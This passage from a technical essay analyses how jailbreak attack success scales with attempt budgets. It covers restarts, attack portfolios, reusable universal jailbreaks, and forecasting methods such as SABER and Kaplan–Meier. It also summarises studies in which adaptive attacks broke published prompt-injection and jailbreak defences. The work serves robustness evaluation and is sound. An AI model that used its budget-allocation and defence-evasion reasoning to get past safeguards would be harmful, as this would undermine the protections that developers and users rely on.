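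This makes pooled data misleading. In the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, each request has a constant hazard, so restarting saves no attempts at any cutoff. But restarts look useful by every test above, because the pooled median is 18 attempts, the mean is infinite and the pooled hazard falls steadily. A tester has to apply the hazard condition to each request separately.

Restarts could help explain why published attacks slow down. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 rose only from 53.5% to 63.5% between steps 500 and 1,000. A tester could instead make two fresh runs of 500 steps per request. If the requests are all alike and the slowdown comes from stuck runs, the second run should succeed as often as the first, bringing the total to 78.4%. If each request has its own constant hazard, the total should still be 63.5%. A result in between would suggest a mixture of the two causes.

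A defence can look much stronger than it is if the tester makes only one long run per request. In the example where a run succeeds at step 10 or step 10,000, one run of 5,000 steps per request gives a success rate of 20%. An attacker who splits the same 5,000 steps into 500 runs of 10 steps will almost certainly succeed on every request. The attacker doesn't need to know the right cutoff, since restarting according to Luby's sequence leads to success in only about 325 steps on average.

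### Many short runs or a few long ones

Attack designers already choose between these options, often without explaining why. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced the rewriting attack PAIR, found that many short streams generally worked well and used 30 streams of three rounds, for at most 90 queries. Franco's study allows almost the same number, at most 96, but divides them into eight streams of 12 rounds, so its search restarts after 12 failures instead of three.

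The choice of short streams is based on an experiment that let streams run for up to 12 rounds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that success was most likely on the first or second query and that further rounds brought diminishing returns. This fits a falling hazard within each stream, but unequal difficulty among requests would produce the same pattern. If unequal difficulty is the whole explanation, 30 streams of three rounds would do no better than eight streams of 12.

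Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of streams for a rewriting attack on the open model Vicuna. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests with one stream and 64% with five streams of up to five rounds each. If all requests were equally hard and the streams were independent, a 16% success rate with one stream would imply 58% with five, so the measured gain is about what we would expect from fresh runs. The same calculation overestimates the gain for DeepInception, an attack that uses a fixed template. Its success rate rose from 32% with one response per request to 66% with five, while the same assumptions would give 85%. This suggests that requests differed more in difficulty for DeepInception.

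The change in protocol also reversed the ranking of the two attacks, from a 32-point lead for rewriting to a 50-point lead for DeepInception. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the whole change to the number of responses, because extra streams also give the rewriting attack more starting points. The experiment also doesn't show that restarting beats continuing, because five streams use up to five times as many rounds as one. The fair comparison would be a single stream of 25 rounds.

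*MT-JailBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tests multi-turn attacks under two budgets. One follows each attack's original design with up to 50 interactions, and the other allows 10 interactions and no restart after a failure. Some attacks depended on the budget much more than others, but the smaller budget both removed restarts and allowed fewer interactions, so the effect of restarts alone is unknown.

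Xiao and colleagues came closest to a fair test in the suffix experiment described earlier, where splitting 500 updates across about ten runs often worked better than a single run. Many other suffix attacks still use one long run, and the default run lengths listed in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* differ by up to a factor of four.

Some recent attacks combine short runs with deliberate variety. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) describes an attack with six parallel threads, each starting with a different strategy. Its main comparisons allow only ten queries in total, or fewer than two per thread if the threads share them equally. Different starting strategies make it less likely that all the threads fail for the same reason, but they also make the attack partly a portfolio of strategies.

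The order in which an attack explores its options can also affect how many queries it needs. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 50 runs of a tree-search attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, used more queries on average and had a heavier tail. A solver stuck in a subtree that contains no solution behaves the same way. Fifty runs are too few to show whether the tail is a power law.

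"Restart" has more than one meaning in this literature. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed their random search up to ten runs of 10,000 steps and found that one run was usually enough. They also use the word for sampling another response to an attack that involves no search, and those restarts are independent attempts with a constant hazard. They needed up to 100 of these to reach a 100% success rate on Claude 2.1, a 2023 model. Some of those successes are doubtful, because they estimated their judge's false positives on that model at around 20%.

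## Portfolios: spreading one budget over several attacks

An attacker can keep several searches going instead of restarting one, give each a share of the budget, and stop when any succeeds. The searches can be copies of one method or different methods. Computer scientists call such a set a portfolio, a term borrowed from finance. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, treated algorithms the way an investor treats risky assets, and combined algorithms into programs that performed better than any of the individual algorithms.

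### Lower mean and lower risk

Two of the three researchers described the method in a patent. Huberman and Lukose, in *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, consider two solvers that take turns on one processor. If solver 1 gets a fraction $f_1$ of the time and solver 2 gets the remaining $f_2$, each runs more slowly than it would alone, and the portfolio finishes at

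$$T = \min\left(\frac{T_1}{f_1},\, \frac{T_2}{f_2}\right).$$

If the two running times are independent, the portfolio's survival function is $S(t) = S_1(f_1 t)\,S_2(f_2 t)$.

Suppose a solver takes either 1 minute or 100 minutes, with equal probability. Its mean is 50.5 minutes and its standard deviation, which Huberman and Lukose use as the measure of risk, is 49.5. Now run two copies, one with 90% of the processor and the other with 10%. If the main copy is quick, it finishes after 1.1 minutes instead of 1. If it is slow, there is an even chance that the second copy is quick and finishes after 10 minutes. Only when both are slow does the search take 111 minutes. The mean falls to 30.8 minutes and the standard deviation to 46.5. (A user who knew that quick runs take one minute could do better still by restarting every minute, with a mean of two minutes.)

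The gain depends on how the two running times are related.

| Search | Mean (minutes) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Two copies, always quick or slow together | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Two copies, unrelated | 30.8 | 46.5 |
| Two copies, one quick whenever the other is slow | 5.6 | 4.4 |

If both copies fail on the same occasions, the second only takes time away from the first. Huberman and Lukose found the same pattern when they varied the correlation from 0.42 to −0.42 in their own example.

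They also tested the method on graph colouring. From 10,000 runs of a backtracking solver on one network of 100 points, they calculated that giving a second copy 1.3% of the running time minimised risk, while giving it 6% minimised the mean. With the 1.3% share on 20 other random networks, the portfolio was on average 22% faster and 10% less risky. The best share is small because the solver has a good chance of finishing quickly, so a second copy needs little time to find a solution when the first is slow.

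### When one solver should get everything

*Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Gomes and Selman, 2013), first presented in 1997, compared four versions of a backtracking solver on Latin squares. The versions differed in how they broke ties between cells and in the order in which they tried symbols. In many cases, one version had finished a larger share of its runs than the others at every running time. Mixing versions then has no benefit, because if $S_1(t)$ is below $S_2(t)$ for every $t$, replacing a copy of solver 2 with a copy of solver 1 can only help.

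On an empty square with 20 rows, however, one version had finished more of its runs up to about five backtracks, and a steadier version had finished more after that. Gomes and Selman calculated the results of running different mixtures of the two in parallel, with one copy per processor. With $n_1$ copies of the first and $n_2$ of the second, the chance that all are still running at time $t$ is $S_1(t)^{n_1} S_2(t)^{n_2}$.

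The best mixture depended on the number of processors. With two, both should run the steadier version. With five, running three copies of the steadier version and two of the fast-starting one gave the lowest mean, but with slightly more risk. With 20, all should run the fast-starting version, which then had both the lowest mean and the lowest risk. A solver with a 30% chance of finishing almost at once is risky on its own, but the chance that none of 20 independent copies finishes that quickly is less than 1 in 1,000.

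These results measure elapsed time. If twenty copies running in parallel finish in a tenth of the time one copy takes, they do twice as much work in total, so the best portfolio for an attacker with a deadline may be a poor one for an attacker who pays per attempt.

### Two attacks, 100 attempts

For attacks on AI models, the relation across requests matters most. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 per attempt on half of the requests and 0.001 on the rest. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeds on practically all of the first half and $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, of the second, for a total of 54.8% of all requests.

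The attacker could instead spend 50 attempts per request on this attack and 50 on another with the same pair of success probabilities. The result depends on which requests the second attack works well on.

| Requests on which the second attack is strong | Broken with 50 + 50 attempts | Attempts needed to break 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The same half | 54.8% | about 3,900 |
| A half chosen at random | 77.4% | about 3,200 |
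| The other half | practically 100% | 14 |

The two attacks have identical success rates at every budget when run separately, so a tester could not tell from their individual curves which row applies.

For a given request, let $X$ be the probability that all 50 attempts with the first attack fail, and $Y$ the same for the second. The share of requests still unbroken is the average of $XY$ over requests, which is

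$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \text{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The first term is 22.6% in all three cases. The covariance is +22.6 percentage points if the attacks fail on the same requests, zero if their failures are unrelated, and −22.6 points if their strengths are opposite.

Unlike restarts, a portfolio can shorten a heavy tail that comes from hard requests, because a request that is hard for one attack may be easy for another. If two attacks have power-law tails with exponents $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and a request's difficulty for one is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, the share of requests still unbroken falls like $N^{-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)}$ as the budget $N$ grows.

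The Beta(0.4, 4) pool described earlier needed about 370,000 attempts per request to reach a 99% success rate. If the attempts are split equally between two unrelated attacks, each with this distribution, about 2,340 in total are enough. The mean number of attempts is still infinite, because the combined exponent is 0.8. A third such attack would raise the exponent to 1.2 and make the mean finite.

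Real attacks are probably related. A model's developer may have trained it especially hard on some topics, or a filter may block those topics whatever the wording. Requests on those topics would then be hard for every attack.

Published results rarely show how often different attacks succeed on the same requests. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on the same 50 requests with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Its main results give only the best attack's success rate for each pair. If the best attack succeeded on half the requests, the four together could have succeeded on anywhere from half to all of them.

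### Rankings that reverse

Which of two attacks works better can depend on the budget, as it did for ADV-LLM and random text alteration in the GPT-4.1-mini tests by Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also tested Jailbreak-R1, which uses a model trained to rewrite requests with a variety of strategies. In the table, the rates at one and 15 attempts come from their fitted Beta distributions, and the rates at 200 and 1,000 are measured. All the rates are based on the same judge.

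| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Text alteration | Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% | 20% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% | 79% |
| 200 | 66.9% | 83.3% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 92.6% | 99.97% |

ADV-LLM is the best of the three attacks at one attempt and the worst at 15. Its fitted distribution, Beta(0.16, 0.44), is concentrated at both ends, meaning that the attack works nearly every time on some requests and almost never on others. Extra attempts add little in either case. Text alteration seldom works at the first attempt, but fewer requests are almost immune to it, and its fitted curve crosses ADV-LLM's at about nine attempts. Jailbreak-R1 overtakes ADV-LLM at the third attempt.

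A benchmark that allows one attempt per request would therefore select the attack that is weakest at larger budgets. A defence tuned against that attack might do little to stop the others.

The success rates in the table are averages over requests, and an attack with a lower average at every budget can still be the only one that works on certain requests. An attacker with more than a few attempts may therefore do better by not using them all on Jailbreak-R1, even though it has the highest average at those budgets. This differs from running solvers on a single problem, where a solver that is behind at every running time adds nothing.

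If the second attack in the two-attack example had a success probability of 0.4 on its strong half instead of 0.5, its success rate would be lower than the first attack's at every budget. Splitting the budget evenly would still break practically every request if the second attack were strong on the half where the first is weak. A tester therefore needs the outcome for each request under each attack to decide whether a weaker attack belongs in the portfolio.

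### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive attacker

The same number of attempts can take far more queries with one attack than with another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries per step, or 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix. An attacker with a fixed budget has to weigh the quality of each attempt against the number of attempts.

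Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested whether a small trial can guide this choice. The attacker wanted to find the single query most likely to draw a specified harmful output from the target, and could generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The researchers set the price of a Sonnet query at 10 to 100 times that of a Haiku query. Budgets ranged from the price of 10,000 Haiku queries to the price of 90,000.

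The researchers took 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, extrapolated from the best of them, and predicted which model would produce the better query if given the whole budget. Across 223 settings, the prediction was right 63% of the time. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the prediction was right 79% of the time.

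Nine percentage points is a small advantage, and the 223 settings may be weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they all compare the same two models, often at similar budgets. The 79% is more encouraging, since a wrong choice matters little when the two options are nearly equal. But an attacker can't know beforehand which cases have a large difference. The forecasts also tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation.

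Quality alone is a poor guide, as one example from the experiment shows. Sonnet's best query was better than Haiku's at any given number of queries, and it improved faster as the number grew. But the same money bought ten times as many queries from Haiku, which produced a better result. The forecast predicted this correctly.

Jones and colleagues tested only strategies that spend the whole budget on one model. When a forecast is right 63% of the time, splitting the budget may be safer. With a price ratio of 10 and a budget of 50,000, for instance, an even split buys 25,000 Haiku queries and 2,500 Sonnet queries. The attacker keeps the better of the two results, but makes only half as many queries to the model that would have won.

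### Attacks that aren't in the portfolio

A tester can only include attacks they know about, so the portfolio's success rate is a lower limit on what an attacker with more options, and enough budget to try them, could achieve. Nasr and colleagues showed that the gap can be large. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting the method to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

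The methods weren't new. Each one proposes prompts, scores the results and uses the scores to produce the next batch. The researchers used gradient-based optimisation, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the changes, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked every attack by hand to guard against false successes.

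One defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a standard set of attacks, but the adapted search succeeded 96% of the time. For two defences that rely on extra instructions in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four filters for detecting malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

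Knowledge of the defence helped too. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. A search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details, the search found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Old attacks give a false picture of robustness because their failures are correlated. When a developer trains a model on a collection of known attacks, or builds a filter from them, the whole collection fails together. Adding more attacks of the same kind to the test then changes little. To benefit from diversity, a portfolio has to include attacks that the defence wasn't built to stop.

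The success rate of an adaptive program isn't an upper limit on how often attacks can succeed either. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Hundreds of people trying different ideas are a large portfolio, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant did better than the program, or that the people made no more attempts than it did.

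Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost, so their results don't show whether attack costs are heavy-tailed. A defence that an adapted attack eventually breaks may still greatly increase the cost of most attacks.

The set of available attacks also changes over time. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. A stronger attacker model can therefore raise the success rate against an unchanged target, so a test made with last year's attackers goes out of date. A few early Llama models resisted attacks better than their scores would predict, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety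 training.

They also note that automated methods don't naturally produce some strategies that people have discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns of conversation, but that these strategies transfer well between models. Once someone has found one, anyone can add it to a portfolio without repeating the search.

### Jailbreaks that work more than once

So far, each request has needed its own search. If one jailbreak works on many requests, the attacker pays for the search only once. Let the search cost $C$ attempts, let the finished jailbreak work with probability $q$ each time the attacker uses it, and let the attacker have $R$ requests. The average cost per request is

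$$\frac{C}{R} + \frac{1}{q}.$$

Suppose the search for a reusable jailbreak takes 100,000 attempts and the jailbreak then works 75% of the time. That is far too many attempts for one request, but the average falls to about 101 per request over 1,000 requests and about 1.4 over a million. If a separate search for each request would take 500 attempts on average, the reusable jailbreak takes fewer attempts in total from the 201st request onwards. FAR.AI estimated that no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested cost less than $14,000, but spread over 10,000 requests, a $14,000 search would cost only $1.40 per request.

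Nasr and colleagues used a search of this kind against Data Sentinel, a defence that checks whether incoming text has taken over a model's task. Their attacker model searched for a single piece of text to put in front of any input, and they rewarded it for its average success over many inputs. The text it found got past the defence every time and switched the model to the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

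A heavy tail gives a developer less protection when a jailbreak is reusable. A few very long searches can protect the hardest requests if every request needs its own search, but an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works on all of them has to search only once. If that attacker shares the jailbreak, others may not have to search at all.

Many attackers searching at the same time also shorten the wait for the first success. Under the earlier power law $69/(69+t)$, the mean for one person is infinite. If ten people search independently, the probability that none has succeeded after $t$ attempts each is $\left(69/(69+t)\right)^{10}$, and the first success comes after about eight attempts each on average. This assumes that long searches are due to bad luck, because if the model is hard to break, all ten people will be slow.

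Sharing also has a drawback for attackers, because a jailbreak that many people use is easier for the developer to notice, and a fix stops it for everyone at once. The jailbreak's lifetime therefore limits how many requests can share the search cost. A test that starts a new search for every request doesn't measure that lifetime.

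## Predicting success at large budgets from small tests

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker. Someone who has made 100 attempts on each request may want to know how many requests would break after 10,000 attempts on each. For budgets up to 100 attempts, they can estimate the number from their data without assuming anything about how difficulty varies between requests. Any forecast for a larger budget requires such an assumption.

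### Within the tested range

Searches in a test often stop after different numbers of attempts, for instance because a usage quota runs out. Suppose a tester attacks ten requests. Five searches succeed, at attempts 3, 8, 20, 60 and 150. The other five stop without success, after 10, 50, 100, 200 and 200 attempts. The tester wants to know what share of the requests would still be unbroken after 200 attempts each.

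Counting all five stopped searches as unbroken gives a survival estimate of 50%, which is probably too high, because three of them ended early and might have succeeded later. Dropping all five gives 0%, since only successes remain. Treating a stopped search as a success at the point where it stopped also makes survival look too low. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) explains this bias for programs that detect sudden changes in a stream of data.

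The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of medical statistics, counts each search for exactly as long as it lasted. At each attempt number $t_j$ where a success occurred, let $n_j$ be the number of searches still running just before it and $d_j$ the number that succeeded. Then $d_j/n_j$ estimates the hazard, and

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

This is the earlier product formula for the survival function, with estimated hazards in place of the true ones. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) uses the same estimator for patients whose follow-up may end before the event of interest. For the ten requests it gives:

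| Attempt | Searches running | Successes | Factor | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80.0% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 68.6% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 54.9% |
| 150 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 36.6% |

The search that stopped after ten attempts counts only in the first two rows. The estimated ASR@200 is 63.4%. Its standard error is large, about 19 percentage points, because only three searches were still running at the last success. Adding up the estimated survival function from 0 to 199 gives 112, the average number of attempts per request under a limit of 200. The estimate does not extend past 200 attempts.

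The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that searches stop for reasons unrelated to how hard the request is to break. If the tester gives up early on requests that look hopeless, the remaining searches are on easier requests and the estimated success rate is too high. When every search has the same limit and nothing else cuts it short, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share of requests still unbroken.

A tester who keeps attacking a request after the first success learns more about it. If $k$ of $n$ independent attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

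$$1-\binom{n-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{n}{N},$$

the share of all possible selections of $N$ attempts that contain a success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 19.1%. Researchers testing code-writing models introduced this estimator in 2021. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any $N$ up to $n$.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that when $N$ is larger than $n$, $n$ attempts can't give an unbiased estimate of $1-(1-\theta)^N$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $\theta$. The average value of any estimate based on $n$ attempts is a polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $n$, while $1-(1-\theta)^N$ has degree $N$, so the two can't be equal for every $\theta$.

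### Why the simplest forecast is too low

The most obvious way to forecast anyway is to take $k_i/n$ as the success probability of request $i$ and compute

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k_i}{n}\right)^N\right]$$

over the $K$ requests. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Feng and colleagues use it as their baseline and point out that Hughes and colleagues estimated their Best-of-N success rates with the same approximation.

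The plug-in forecast assigns a success probability of zero to any request with no success in the test, so it treats that request as unbreakable at any budget. Suppose every request in a pool has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt and the tester makes 100 attempts on each. About 61% of the requests will show no success, so the forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts will be about 39%, while the true rate is 99.3%.

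A request with just one success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%, for 1,000 attempts. So when $N$ is at least ten times $n$, the plug-in forecast is almost exactly the success rate the tester has already measured at $n$, and in effect it predicts that the attacker will break no more requests.

The forecast is also biased for requests that did show successes. The function $1-(1-\theta)^N$ flattens as $\theta$ rises, so overestimating $\theta$ by chance raises the forecast less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) measured the combined effect on reasoning benchmarks, where success means a correct answer. It used ten attempts per task to estimate the average success rate over all budgets from 1 to 60. The plug-in estimate was off by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with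 2.9 for a method that first fits a distribution of success probabilities. Within the tested range, however, the unbiased estimator was more accurate than the fitted distribution on every collection of tasks.

### How SABER makes a forecast

Feng and colleagues' method is SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk). It also starts from the counts $k_i$, but it estimates the distribution of success probabilities across all requests rather than a fixed probability for each one.

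If the success probabilities follow a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution, the chance of seeing $k$ successes in $n$ attempts on a randomly chosen request is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+a,\;n-k+b)}{B(a,b)}.$$

This is the Beta-binomial distribution. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all the requests and finds the values $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ that make the product largest. In practice a computer maximises the logarithm,

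$$\ell(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log B(k_i+a,\;n-k_i+b)-K\log B(a,b),$$

which leaves out terms that don't depend on $a$ or $b$.

Zero successes on a request now count as evidence that its success probability is low, and the other requests are used to estimate how low. In the Beta(0.4, 4) pool from earlier, a request with no successes in 100 attempts has an average success probability of 0.38%, and there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the next 900 attempts will succeed. The plug-in forecast puts that chance at zero. A tester could instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the fractions $k_i/n$, but this treats noisy estimates as exact, and the formula fails for any request with no successes because it needs the logarithm of zero.

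The last step uses the power law derived earlier, by which the unbroken share is roughly $cN^{-a}$ for large $N$. It is also roughly $cn^{-a}$ at the test budget, so dividing one by the other removes the constant $c$:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat a}.$$

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimate, because it starts from the success rate measured at $n$. It doesn't depend on $\hat b$, and it corrects part of the error when the true distribution isn't quite a Beta. In their test of random text alteration on GPT-4.1-mini, about 23% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts under one judge. The estimate for 1,000 attempts was that 10.6% would still be unbroken, which implies an exponent of about 0.33, but the actual figure was 7.4%.

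To get a 95% confidence interval for the forecast, the tester computes the forecast at both ends of the exponent's interval, $\hat a \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}(\hat a)$. With 159 requests from the Beta(0.4, 4) pool and 100 attempts on each, the standard error of $\hat a$ is about 0.05. A typical interval for the forecast at 1,000 attempts would then run from 87% to 91.5%.

That interval is too narrow if the forecast is meant for the wider population of requests, because the formula treats the measured ASR@$n$ as exact. On 159 requests, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points at 100 attempts, which adds about 1.4 points to the standard error of the forecast, compared with about 1.2 from the exponent. Tironi and colleagues compute intervals that also allow for the limited number of tasks. With 30 tasks and five attempts on each, their intervals were 25 to 30 points wide and contained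 the reference value, based on 80 attempts per task, for all 20 models tested.

### From a target rate to a budget

Solving the anchored formula for $N$ gives the number of attempts per request needed to reach a target success rate $\tau$:

$$\hat N_\tau = n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat a}.$$

Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the budget needed to reach a given success rate as a measure of robustness, and their published code computes it. This budget is easy to interpret but much less certain than the forecast of a success rate. In the example above, the estimated budget for a 99% success rate is about 360,000 attempts per request, but it ranges from about 75,000 to 4.4 million over the same interval for the exponent.

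Because $\hat a$ appears in this formula as $1/\hat a$, a smaller exponent means the attacker needs a larger budget, which favors the developer. Suppose 26.4% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the target is a 95% success rate. With $\hat a = 0.8$ the attacker needs about 800 attempts per request, and with $\hat a = 0.2$ about 410,000. Feng and colleagues get this backwards when they explain the formula, writing that risk grows rapidly when $\hat a$ is small, so that a high success rate may need only a modest budget.

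### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests for all 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. They drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, forecast the success rate at 1,000, and compared the result with the rate from the full data. They repeated this five times. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the plug-in forecasts by 12.04. (The paper's introduction puts SABER's error at 1.25 points, but the detailed results support 1.66.) Four of the combinations show the range:

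| Attack and target | Judge | True ASR@1000 | Plug-in | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text alteration, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text alteration, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

SABER's largest error is in the second row. When the success rate is near 100%, an error of a few percentage points can be large relative to the share of requests still unbroken. In the last row, SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would be unbroken, but the true share was 1.3%.

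Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact, so the method tends to make models look more robust than they are. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but don't identify its cause. The forecasts would be too low if the exponent rose with the number of attempts, as Biroli found on other models.

The tests of the budget formula were less demanding. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many attempts would reach a 95% success rate. Their closest prediction was 466, against a true number of 484. The other two were 382 against 320, and 197 against 223. All three true numbers were less than two and a half times the test budget, and the last was only 23 attempts above it. The other nine combinations could not be used to test the formula because they had either passed 95% by 200 attempts or not reached it by 1,000.

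Testers also have to decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated the exponent most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. In the real data, the division hardly mattered. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 each. (The paper gives this total as 80,000, but 40 × 200 is 8,000.) The simulation assumed that the Beta distribution was exactly right. Ten attempts per request provide little direct information about success probabilities far below 10%, so a forecast based on them depends heavily on the distribution's assumed shape near zero.

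### Fitting a line or fitting a distribution

Hughes and colleagues made their earlier Best-of-N forecasts by using least squares to fit a straight line to the points on their logarithmic plot, then extending the line.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in the method. Least squares assumes that the points have independent errors of equal size. But the points all come from the same attempts, so an unlucky sample shifts many of them together, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also not be a power law, or may become one only at budgets the test doesn't reach.

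The last fault can cause a large error. Suppose the unbroken share after $N$ attempts is $0.98N^{-0.5}+0.02N^{-0.05}$, as might happen if 2% of the requests were much harder than the rest. On log-log axes, a line through the values at 1 and 100 attempts has a slope of about −0.47, and extending it to a million attempts gives an unbroken share of 0.15%. The true share is 1.1%, about seven times as large, and almost all of it comes from the harder requests.

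Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of success probabilities across requests. A test with $n$ attempts per request can't measure probabilities below about $1/n$, but it does show how many requests fall in that range. Their distributional estimator sorts the requests into bins by measured success rate, with those with no successes in the lowest bin. It then chooses the distribution that best matches the bin counts and uses it to compute the success rate at larger budgets.

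Schaeffer and colleagues compared the distributional estimate with least squares on artificial data with a known exponent. The distributional estimate had about a tenth of the relative error, and needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. This reduction in computation applies to estimating the exponent, and the estimates can't be checked the same way on real attacks, whose true exponent is unknown. When the researchers gave both methods all the available real data, the estimates agreed closely for mathematics problems and less closely for jailbreaks. They suspect the jailbreak estimates agreed less because Hughes and colleagues had stopped each search at its first success.

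Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that estimator, later found that its binned fit puts too much weight on success probabilities near zero, which makes its forecasts too low at large budgets. They replaced the binned fit with the Beta-binomial likelihood that SABER also uses. On jailbreak requests, mathematics problems and programming problems, their forecasts came closest to the success rates measured from 10,000 real attempts per problem. Forecasts from the straight line were the least accurate and sometimes put the success rate above 100%.

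Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the tester allocates attempts. Each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the request with the fewest attempts. Hard requests therefore get most of the attempts, which makes sense because they determine the success rate at large $N$. The likelihood remains valid because the choice of request depends only on past results. In simulations, this worked much better than equal allocation when a pool contained one very hard request among many easy ones. On the real data, they couldn't isolate the effect of the allocation rule.

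The anchored formula needs a success rate measured at one common budget. If some requests received more attempts than others, the tester can anchor at a budget that every request reached, even if that is a single attempt, or compute the forecast from $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ alone. Feng and colleagues compared the two options with randomly varying numbers of attempts. When they forecast the rate at 200 attempts from an average of 50, the unanchored forecast's average error was 0.8 points smaller. At larger budgets, anchoring was better by 0.2 points. For text alteration on GPT-4.1-mini, the unanchored forecast at 200 attempts was 78.3%, and the true rate was 83.3%.

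### How far a forecast can reach

All these methods have been tested only over short ranges. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the true rates stop at 1,000 attempts, ten times the usual test budget. Kazdan and colleagues used dozens to hundreds of attempts per problem to forecast results at up to 10,000, and they note that AI companies need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that. In Biroli's hundredfold extrapolation, described earlier, the Beta forecast of the unbroken share was already off by a factor of nearly two.

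The curve could bend soon after the test ends. The three pools compared earlier show this: the plain Beta(0.4, 4) pool, the version in which every request has at least a 0.1% chance of breaking per attempt, and the version in which 2% of requests are unbreakable. After 100 attempts per request, 26.4%, 23.9% and 27.9% of requests are unbroken, respectively. With an exponent of 0.4, the budget formula predicts that reaching a 99% success rate takes between 280,000 and 410,000 attempts per request in all three pools. It actually takes about 370,000 in the plain pool and 2,070 in the pool with a minimum chance. The third pool never reaches 99%, because 2% of its requests can't be broken.

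A more flexible distribution can help if the data already show signs of such a bend. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can represent a separate cluster of very hard requests, and use a standard statistical criterion to select the number of components. With five attempts per task on their largest benchmark, they got a single component every time, so the extra flexibility may go unused in small tests.

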